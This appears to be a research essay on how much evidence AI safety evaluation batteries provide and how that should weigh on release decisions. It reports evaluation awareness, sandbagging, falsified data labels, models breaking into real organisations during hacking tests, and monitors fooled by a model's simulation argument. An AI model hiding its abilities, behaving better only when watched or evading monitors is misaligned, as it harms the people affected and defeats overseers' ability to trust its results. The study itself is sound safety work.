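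A mislabelled benchmark will rank models differently from the others under its label and similarly to those under a different one, as BBQ does. Reading the questions often shows why. If the format may be the cause, examiners can put the same requests to the same models both as multiple-choice questions and as ordinary messages. Any change in the ranking would come from the format alone. A negative correlation is also worth checking for simple mistakes, such as a column with reversed scores, before interpreting it.

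None of these checks measures how often two benchmarks miss the same unsafe model. Measuring that requires a set of models known to be unsafe. Suppose a developer trains 100 models to misbehave in a known way, 50 of them pass each of two benchmarks, and safe models always pass both. If 25 of the unsafe models pass both, the benchmarks' errors are independent, and passing both has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of safety. If the same 50 pass both, the second benchmark adds nothing, and the ratio is 2, the same as for a single pass. If only ten pass both, the benchmarks tend to catch different models, and the ratio is 10. As with a positive control, though, models deliberately trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than a model that became unsafe by accident.

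## Which assumptions do whole batteries share?

Benchmarks that rank models quite differently can still pass the same unsafe model if they rely on the same condition. Most batteries rely on four:

- the model behaves in tests as it does in use;
- the graders are right;
- the testers have drawn out what the model can do;
- the test environment works as its builders think it does.

If one of these assumptions fails, an unsafe model may pass many tests at once. Studies and incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how each assumption can fail, and sometimes how often.

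### Does the model behave in tests as it does in use?

Refusal benchmarks, agent tests and red-team exercises all record what a model does while someone is testing it. If an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well because of it, its results look just like a safe model's. This recognition, whether stated or acted on, is called evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, when they showed that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts that resembled ordinary use.

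Developers often measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The GPT figures in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

| Model | Setting | What counted as awareness | Share of runs |
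|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Signs of it in the chain of thought | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | The same | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception tests, "xhigh" effort | Statements in the chain of thought | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, "max" effort | The same | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's automated audits | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 32% |
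| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | The same | 43% |

The newer model has the higher rate in each setting. The rates from different settings aren't comparable, because they count different things.

Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it thinks that with so much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In effect, it gives those low rates a likelihood ratio close to 1. An outside evaluator had already declined to issue an alignment assessment of another leading model for a similar reason.

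The awareness that Astra put into words can't by itself justify so much caution. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $r$ when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, and that it recognises a share $s$ of the runs. The measured rate $m$ is then $(1-s)\,r$, so

$$r=\frac{m}{1-s}$$

If Astra recognised 50.6% of the runs as tests, its true rate would be about twice the measured 0.17%, or 0.34%. For its true rate to be as high as Sol's 36%, it would have to recognise more than 99.5% of them. Apollo's caution makes more sense if Astra often recognises tests without saying so, or if it recognises them mainly in the runs where it would otherwise have misbehaved.

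### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

OpenAI calls it metagaming when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It is oversight gaming only if the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an off-limits target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. Astra metagamed a good deal in this test, but mostly by considering whether the problem was deliberately impossible, which a model can do without noticing that the off-limits target is a trap.

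To find oversight gaming, OpenAI has another model read the chain of thought and judge whether the behaviour followed from the reasoning. The company concedes that this doesn't establish cause and effect. cheema makes a related complaint about Anthropic's 43% figure, which counts audits in which awareness shaped a choice. According to cheema, the system card gives little idea of whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

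It also matters why a model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a certain kind of request always makes a model suspect a test, it will do so in real use too, and the test is still a fair sample of how the model behaves. But a crudely faked inbox would exist only in the test, so the suspicion it causes would not carry over to real use.

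The most direct way to measure the effect is to change a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity that represents being in a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's post on the system card, quotes the result. The model cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, and other evaluations changed little. *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes similar results from the same experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. Suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

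These experiments suggest that awareness made the two models look somewhat safer against misuse than they were. Anthropic offers another explanation, that Opus 4.6 may spot misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested. Suppressing that check would then remove a defence the model also has in real use.

The experiments may also have left much of the awareness in place. According to thezvi, suppression made Opus 4.6 talk about tests less but had little effect on its unspoken recognition of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model whose output contains a marker linked to recognising a test. Telling this model that it was not in an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment reduced it much less, perhaps because people can also evaluate deployed models. Changing its internal activity was less effective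 than changing its instructions.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates didn't match those in production.

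The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that in simulated hacking exercises where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. This may have the same cause. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the test overstates the danger. AISI hasn't yet established whether this is the case.

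The error therefore runs in both directions, but it produces false passes only when unsafe models behave better in tests. This limits how strong the evidence for safety can be. The suppression experiments found this behavior mainly for misuse, and they don't show why it happens. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that have merely learned habits tied to the look of a test from models that pursue different aims when they think nobody is checking. Test results alone can't show which kind a model is.

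### Are the graders right?

When a model answers in its own words, another language model usually decides whether the answer is harmful. A second grader can catch what the first one misses only if it doesn't have the same blind spot.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how shared mistakes inflate scores. It used models as judges, each marking other models' answers to multiple-choice questions against its own answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was often larger for models from the judge's own provider.

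The size of the effect depends on how often the judge and the model agree when both are wrong. Over 80% of the questions had ten choices. Two models that choose at random among nine wrong answers will agree one time in nine. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 such questions right and a judge gets 80 right, and the judge's 20 mistakes are all on questions that the model also gets wrong. If they agree on wrong answers only by chance, the judge will wrongly accept about two answers and score the model at 62%. If they give the same wrong answer on half of those 20 questions, the score will be 70%.

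Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges that together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system was significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

Using a different kind of judge may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automatic judge, on work that human raters had marked against a rubric. The vendor of one decision model, Jev, warns that it may apply instructions too literally. Language models told to avoid this mistake still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. A second decision model, from a different vendor and with a different underlying model, made errors that correlated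 with the other judges' errors on six of seven panels. The judges may have learned the same habits in training, or the raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics left out. The raters also disagreed with one another on some items, so a few of the shared errors may not be errors.

Neither study measured how often graders miss harm in a safety battery, but Anthropic has reported one real case. After Claude Mythos 5 broke into outside systems during a test, the company found that a new type of monitor, which reads the chain of thought for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the incident. Mythos 5's chain of thought included an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and according to Anthropic, the monitor accepted it. The same type of monitor did catch the other incidents, and Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably. Still, a grader that relies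 on a model's own account of its actions can repeat the model's mistakes.

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November 2026 Anthropic recommended that developers validate AI graders against human experts. This tests the assumption directly, but it requires harmful answers. To show with 95% confidence that a grader misses fewer than 5% of them, a developer would need the grader to catch all of 59 independent harmful answers. A model that passes its tests produces few harmful answers, so most of the 59 would have to come from other models, whose harmful answers may be easier to recognise.

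### Did the testers draw out what the model can do?

When examiners test for a dangerous capability, a success proves that the model has it, but a failure proves only that the model didn't succeed with the tools, instructions and time it was given. Counting that failure as a pass always assumes that the testers did well at elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. Red-team exercises rest on a similar assumption, since a more skilful attacker might succeed where others failed.

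In Anthropic's biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams of experts used the model on difficult research tasks, and no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's comment that the teams had significant operational problems with particular products and tools, which didn't necessarily reflect the model's limits. Anthropic also found that the model often made poor judgments, so the tools don't fully explain the low scores. But nobody knows how high the scores would have been if the tools had worked better.

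Outside testers often have little time or access. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, and thezvi infers from its report that it ran few tests. The early version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so this difference, at least, made METR's results more cautious.

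A model may also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when asked to sandbag, could do so without alerting monitors built to detect it. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This shows that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, says he is very worried that Astra is already sandbagging on safety work it dislikes, but Transformer reports no measurement of how often.

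Poor elicitation is hard to measure because evaluators usually discover it only when someone later gets a better result. None of these cases gives a failure rate.

Elicitation also affects how far developers can rely on the first assumption. Redwood Research argues that if models often notice audits and can strategically hide their misalignment when they do, we shouldn't expect audits to catch even a coherently misaligned model. In theory, developers can measure this ability to hide and trust their audits more if it is weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that this is wrong as a limitation. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities than before, though Anthropic doesn't think they are strong enough to make its argument fail.

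A test of concealment is itself a capability evaluation, which a model passes by scoring low. If a model sandbagged that test, examiners would wrongly conclude that it couldn't deceive them and would put too much trust in every audit it had passed.

### Did the test environment work as described?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The test environments belonged to Irregular, an outside firm, and neither company knew about the fault until Anthropic reviewed its records.

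In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The same partner had built that evaluation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs. The environment may have been faulty in more than seven runs, since a model could have had an open connection and never misused it.

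Two other incidents that year had different causes. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, whereas the Claude models used a path that was already open. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

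These faults were serious enough for someone to notice eventually, but a fault that produces a false pass would be easier to overlook. In some of the Irregular runs, Claude had trouble reaching its intended target and looked for another one. If it had given up, the result would have looked like an ordinary failed attack, and readers might have taken it as a sign of limited ability. When one supplier builds many of the tests, a single fault of this kind could lower the scores on all of them for every model that takes them.

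The open connection also unintentionally tested how Mythos 5 behaves outside a simulation. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had regularly said they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgment. When the company reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

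Anthropic's pre-release tests had found milder misalignment but hadn't warned of anything this severe. A gap in the battery could explain this without evaluation awareness. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope, and this was the situation in which Mythos 5 behaved worst. When Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, in every case after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is unclear what they would do in a real environment.

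### Evidence from outside the tests

Monitoring a model in real use largely avoids the first assumption, because there is no test for it to recognise. It also avoids the fourth, because nobody has to build an environment. But something still has to detect the misbehaviour, and with millions of exchanges that is usually a language model. OpenAI lists further limits: rare failures may take a long time to appear, safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done, and the company's own researchers don't use models as other customers do.

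Monitors that read the chain of thought also depend on the model revealing its intentions there, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's. According to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the company reported in October 2026 testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade them. Such tests at least measure how often a monitor misses something its developer already knows about.

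Deployment simulation falls between a test and real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had both Sol and Astra continue each one, while another model simulated their tools' responses. Monitors flagged seriously misaligned actions in 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra, which is 53% fewer.

Astra's greater awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. If both models misbehaved only in tasks where their reasoning showed no awareness, correcting for the awareness rates in the earlier table (2.8% for Sol and 9.6% for Astra) would raise Sol's count from 73 to about 75 and Astra's from 34 to about 38. Astra's count would still be about half of Sol's. OpenAI checked more directly by leaving out tasks in which either model showed awareness, and Astra still had 57% fewer flags. Neither calculation can correct for awareness that doesn't appear in a model's chain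 of thought.

The simulation also has to be realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% if it couldn't tell them apart. This is fairly good, but it is one language model's judgment of another's simulation. The monitors that flagged the actions were also language models, so the whole exercise depends on graders and an artificial environment.

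Interpretability research can study what a model believes without relying on what the model says. In the Mythos 5 incident, it provided weak evidence that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that a probe for evaluation awareness may respond to the format of a prompt rather than to the model's recognition of a test. Interpretability results can also depend on graders. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 depends on a judge model that scores each transcript after an investigator has examined the internal activity.

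So the evidence that best avoids the problem of evaluation awareness often still depends on language models as graders. Suppose again that 20% of unsafe models would pass every test, so a clean test record can multiply the odds of safety by at most 5. This time, 15% would pass because they recognise tests, and another 5% because the grader can't detect their kind of harm. Suppose the developer also monitors the model in use with the same grader, and this would catch every model in the first group. A clean record in both tests and use can then multiply the odds by at most 1/0.05 = 20, because the grader would miss the second group in both.

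Going beyond 20 would take evidence that doesn't depend on that grader, such as complaints from those harmed or people reading a sample of the transcripts. Complaints aren't reliable either. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, neither of the two it could reach had noticed.

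## How should balance and weight guide a release decision?

Some doubt about a model will remain however many evaluations a developer runs, and the developer still has to decide whether to release it, hold it back or keep testing. Keynes left the general problem open. He thought that people who know little but could learn more should often do so first, but that further evidence eventually stops being worth the trouble. He could find no principle for locating that point. He also found it "highly perplexing" whether someone choosing between two equally probable prospects should prefer the one with more evidence behind it.

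### What is free evidence worth?

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson argued in 1931, after a year at Keynes's university, Cambridge, that evidence is valuable because it lets people make better choices. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) illustrates her argument with a bag of coloured coins. Suppose red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins land heads 30% of the time, and 40% of the coins are red. A gambler who can't see a coin's colour should expect heads half the time, so he gains nothing on average from an even $1 bet on either side. If he sees the colour first, he can bet on heads with a red coin, winning 60 cents on average, and on tails with a blue one, winning 40 cents, which gives him an overall average of 48 cents a bet.

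If blue coins instead landed heads 60% of the time, he would bet on heads with either colour, so seeing the colour would be worth nothing.

According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in the 1920s, in two unpublished pages on "Weight or the Value of Knowledge". I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. It uses expected utility, which is the average of how good an act's possible outcomes are, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of a free test. Good showed that

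$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j\sum_i P(H_i\mid E_k)\,u_{ij}\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The left side is the expected utility of seeing the result and then choosing, and the right side is that of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because looking first lets someone pick the best act for each result instead of using one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one on the whole country.

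The difference between the two sides is the value of the information. It is positive if some possible result would make a different act better, and zero otherwise.

### A release decision after six passes

Suppose releasing a model gains 1 if the model is safe and loses 9 if it isn't, and holding it back gains and loses nothing. If the probability of safety is $p$, the expected utility of release is

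$$p-9(1-p)=10p-9$$

The expected utility of release is positive only if $p$ is above 90%. In the earlier example where a fifth of unsafe models pass every test of one kind, $p$ is 82.5% after six passes. Release then has an expected utility of about −0.75, so the developer should hold the model back.

More passes of the same kind can't raise the probability above 83.3%, and a failure would reduce it to zero. The developer would hold the model back in every case, so these tests can't change the decision on their own.

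A test that doesn't depend on the shared assumption could change the decision. If an unsafe model passes it half the time, the probability of a pass is about 91.2%, and a pass would raise the probability of safety to 90.4%. Releasing the model would then have an expected utility of 0.04. After a failure, the developer would hold the model back, for a utility of 0. The value of the test is therefore about 0.912 × 0.04, or 0.036.

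The table compares this with other evidence the developer could seek. The audit is the earlier check on whether a shared grader works.

| Further evidence | Result that would lead to release | Chance of that result | Probability of safety after it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of tests of the old kind | none | 0% | at most 83.3% | 0 |
| One outside test | a pass | 91% | 90.4% | 0.036 |
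| Two independent outside tests | two passes | 87% | 95.0% | 0.43 |
| An audit of the grader | the grader works | 67% | 98.5% | 0.57 |
| Certain knowledge of whether the model is safe | it is safe | 82% | 100% | 0.82 |

One outside test is more likely than the audit to lead to a release, but it is worth much less because a pass raises the probability to only just above 90%.

These values also provide the stopping rule that Keynes lacked. The developer should stop testing when no plan for further testing is worth more than it costs, including the cost of delay. If a gain of 1 is worth $10 million, the developer should pay up to about $360,000 for one outside test.

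The rule has to apply to whole testing plans, because a test that is worthless alone can be valuable with others. If an unsafe release would lose 12 instead of 9, the developer would need a probability above 92.3% that the model is safe before releasing it. Passing one outside test wouldn't be enough, so that test alone would be worth nothing, but two together would be worth about 0.30. Even a seventh test of the old kind gains a value of about 0.023 if the developer also runs the outside test, because a failure could stop a release that the developer would otherwise make.

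A limited release can be worthwhile for the evidence it provides, even if its own expected utility is negative. Suppose the developer first releases the model to a tenth of its users, which makes the gains and losses a tenth as large. If the model has an 82.5% chance of being safe, this first stage has an expected utility of −0.075. But if monitoring has a 90% chance of exposing an unsafe model before the full release, the whole plan has an expected utility of about 0.53. This assumes that losses grow with the number of users. A single user with instructions for making a pathogen could cause most of the harm in the first stage, in which case the plan would be worse than holding the model back.

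### What does the theorem assume?

The test must not alter what it measures or spoil the available acts. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Abbott asks Costello whether a match is dry, and Costello has checked by lighting it, which makes it useless. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds that the information itself must not change what an act is worth in a given situation. For example, learning who the murderer is can spoil a crime novel.

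Testing a model usually doesn't change it, but it isn't always free. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs. Harm to other people should count too, as in the hacking tests where Claude models broke into real organisations.

The decision-maker must also be sure that she will respond to the evidence correctly, which means updating her probabilities by Bayes's rule and then choosing the best act. If she won't, more testing can do harm. Suppose a developer starts at 50%, plans to run six tests of the old kind, and wrongly treats them as independent. It expects six passes to make the model 98.5% likely to be safe, which would justify release, and it values the plan at 0.43. But about 21% of unsafe models would pass all six tests, so the plan's real expected utility is

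$$0.5\times 1-0.5\times 0.2125\times 9\approx -0.46$$

This developer would do better to run no tests and hold the model back.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception, in which people can't tell exactly what they have learned. In their example, an unmarked clock has a hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can only narrow the direction to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand points to 53, she is left with 52, 53 and 54, and because two of these are even, she thinks an even number is 67% likely. She would then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and lose. The glance misleads her in the same way wherever the hand points, so she should refuse to look before betting. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether evidence works this way. This problem is unlikely to arise with a recorded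 test score.

Good's proof also depends on a particular theory of choice, and it fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence of as well as by what it would cause. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist has put $1 million in a closed box only if she predicted that the chooser would take that box alone and leave a second one containing $1,000. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, so an evidential decision theorist does that. If the psychologist offers him a free look inside first, he refuses, because he knows that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and this would be evidence that the closed box is empty.

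### Should weight count separately?

On the expected-utility view, the amount of evidence behind a probability does not affect the decision once the probability is fixed and nobody can learn more before acting. Suppose two models each have a 92% probability of being safe, but one probability is based on much more evidence. With the original stakes, releasing either model has an expected utility of 0.2.

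If the developer can wait, the model with less evidence may even be the better prospect. Suppose no remaining test would provide new information about the heavily tested model, but the other model, if unsafe, would fail a free test half the time. Running that test and releasing the model only if it passes has an expected utility of 0.92 − 0.04 × 9 = 0.56. On this view, weight matters only insofar as it affects what further evidence could still change. A seventh pass of the old kind, for example, adds a little weight but, on its own, has no value to the release decision.

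Keynes wasn't satisfied with expected utility alone. He thought that, other things being equal, people should prefer the action with the least risk and the most complete knowledge of its results. He even wrote down a coefficient by which one could multiply the good at stake. If $p$ is the probability of success, $q=1-p$, and $w$ is the weight on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient is

$$c=\frac{2pw}{(1+q)(1+w)}$$

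With a 90% chance of success, $c$ is 0.82 at full weight and 0.55 at a weight of one half. Keynes offered this formula only as a convention and doubted that such a formula would solve the problem. It also requires a number for weight, and he thought people could compare weights only in some cases.

Legal scholars have argued about the same question for decades, because a court also has to act on incomplete evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early use of decision theory by John Kaplan. Let $D_{ag}$ be the harm of acquitting a guilty person and $D_{ci}$ the harm of convicting an innocent one. A court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above

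$$\frac{1}{1+D_{ag}/D_{ci}}$$

If these harms are 1 and 9, the threshold is 90%, as in the release example. On this approach, the threshold should vary with the stakes. Some critics object that accused people have a right to equal treatment, but that doesn't give developers a reason to require the same certainty about bioweapons as about rude jokes.

Kaplan's threshold doesn't specify how much evidence the probability must rest on. Defenders of the probabilistic approach, including Kaye and Friedman, answer that if a party holds relevant evidence and doesn't produce it, a court can lower its probability for that party's claim. Readers of a system card could do the same. Suppose developers would publish the result of an obvious outside test 90% of the time if their model were safe and 60% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio of silence, safe to unsafe, is then 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25,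 which lowers the probability of safety from 82.5% to 54%.

Critics call such inferences arbitrary, since the court usually knows nothing about the missing evidence. The 90% and 60% above are invented, too.

 

Because of this difficulty, Dale Nance thinks judges should require a party to produce the evidence and rule against that party on the point if it doesn't, which gives everyone a reason to collect and keep evidence.

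L. Jonathan Cohen goes further and treats legal proof as entirely a matter of weight, which he grades by the relevant challenges that a claim survives. Suppose the police find a man near a burgled house with a stolen object. If he claims to have found it in the street, the prosecution has to show that it couldn't have been there. For Cohen, the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt when its case survives every challenge the defence could raise. By this standard, passing six evaluations that all rely on the same untested assumption would presumably prove little. But as Nance and others object, few challenges clearly succeed or fail, so someone still has to judge how far each one succeeded.

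Imprecise probabilities are another reason to ask for more evidence. In the release example, six passes justify release only if the shared assumption fails in less than about 9.7% of unsafe cases. If someone is willing to say only that this share is between 1% and 20%, her probability of safety ranges from 82.5% to 97.5%, and maximizing expected utility doesn't settle whether she should release. She might reasonably wait until the whole range is above 90%. Ahmed and Salow note that Good raised imprecise probabilities as a difficulty for his theorem.

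A minimum requirement for evidence also makes sense when the developer chooses the tests and other people bear much of the harm. Suppose the developer would receive the whole gain of 1 from a safe release but bear only 3 of the 9 units of loss from an unsafe one. Its threshold would be 75%, so it would release the model at 82.5%. Requiring an outside test before release protects the people who would bear the other 6 units. This justifies the rule by its consequences, without assuming that weight is good in itself.

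### How do developers combine their evidence?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have historically relied on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The debate about using them for advanced AI is still at an early stage. How a safety case should combine its claims depends on whether all of them must be true or only one.

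Suppose two claims are each 90% likely to be true. If the case needs both, it has an 81% chance of holding when the claims are independent and a 90% chance when they always fail together. If the case needs only one, those chances are 99% and 90%. Correlation therefore helps a case that needs every claim and hurts one that needs only one of them.

Setting a threshold for each claim separately can mislead. In a legal example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plaintiff must prove two independent elements and establishes one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.7. Each is above one half, but the probability that both are true is 0.42. A developer who requires 90% for each of several necessary claims could end up well below 90% for the whole case.

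Developers' risk reports bring together very different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and capabilities such as secret keeping and opaque reasoning. The company's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes an overall risk assessment and what Anthropic calls a "risk-benefit determination". Like the release example, such a determination involves a probability of harm and a comparison of what is at stake.

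METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines that report's argument that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development is very low. The review concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and criticises the analytical rigour of the overall argument. METR had access to some non-public material, but most readers don't, so they can check a conclusion like "very low" only if the developer explains how it reached that conclusion from the separate pieces of evidence.

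### What should a report on a battery contain?

A report should begin with the hypothesis, including the harm, the limit on its rate, the product, the version of the model and the date it applies to. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the situation on July 15, before the company released Claude Opus 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about the report. Its conclusions don't automatically apply to the later model.

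The report should then identify any results that follow from others, and show which assumptions each result depends on. The table does this for an invented battery, with a tick where a result depends on an assumption. The likelihood ratios in favour of safety assume that safe models always pass, that the results are otherwise independent, and that every assumption holds.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Model behaves as it does in use | Grader is right | Testers are skilled enough | Environment works |
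|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on 500 harmful requests | 4 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Pass on the first 120 of them | 1 (entailed) | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Pass on an agent test | 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Pass in a red-team exercise, judged by people | 2 | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Clean record in internal use | 3 | | ✓ | | |
| Probability of safety without the results that need the assumption | | 75% | 67% | 97% | 96% |

From a prior of 50%, all the results together give odds of 72 to 1, or 98.6%. The last row gives the estimate when we drop each assumption in turn and ignore every result that depends on it. The estimate still meets a release threshold of 90% if we drop the assumption that the testers were skilled, or the assumption that the environment worked properly. It falls below 90% if we drop the results that depend on the grader, or those that depend on the model behaving in tests as it does in use.

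Dropping an assumption checks the estimate but doesn't replace it. Suppose only the grader is in doubt, with a 10% chance that it is broken and passes everything, whether or not the model is safe. The four results that add evidence then give odds of 16 to 1 that the model is safe, or 94.1%, which is still enough for release. Few developers could state likelihood ratios this exactly, but all of them could fill in the ticks, and readers could then try their own numbers.

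Finally, the report should name the further test most likely to change the verdict and estimate its value. The following comparison of three possible tests uses the invented battery and the same stakes as before.

| Further test | Chance that it would stop the release | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A new list of harmful requests, with the same grader | 0.9% | 0.08 |
| A second, independent red-team exercise | 2.9% | 0.26 |
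| An audit of the grader | 14% | 0.33 |

The red-team exercise is worth almost as much as the audit, although it is much less likely to stop the release. If the model failed the exercise, that would show it is unsafe, and stopping the release would avoid the full loss of 9, whereas finding a broken grader in the audit would only lower the probability of safety to 67%.
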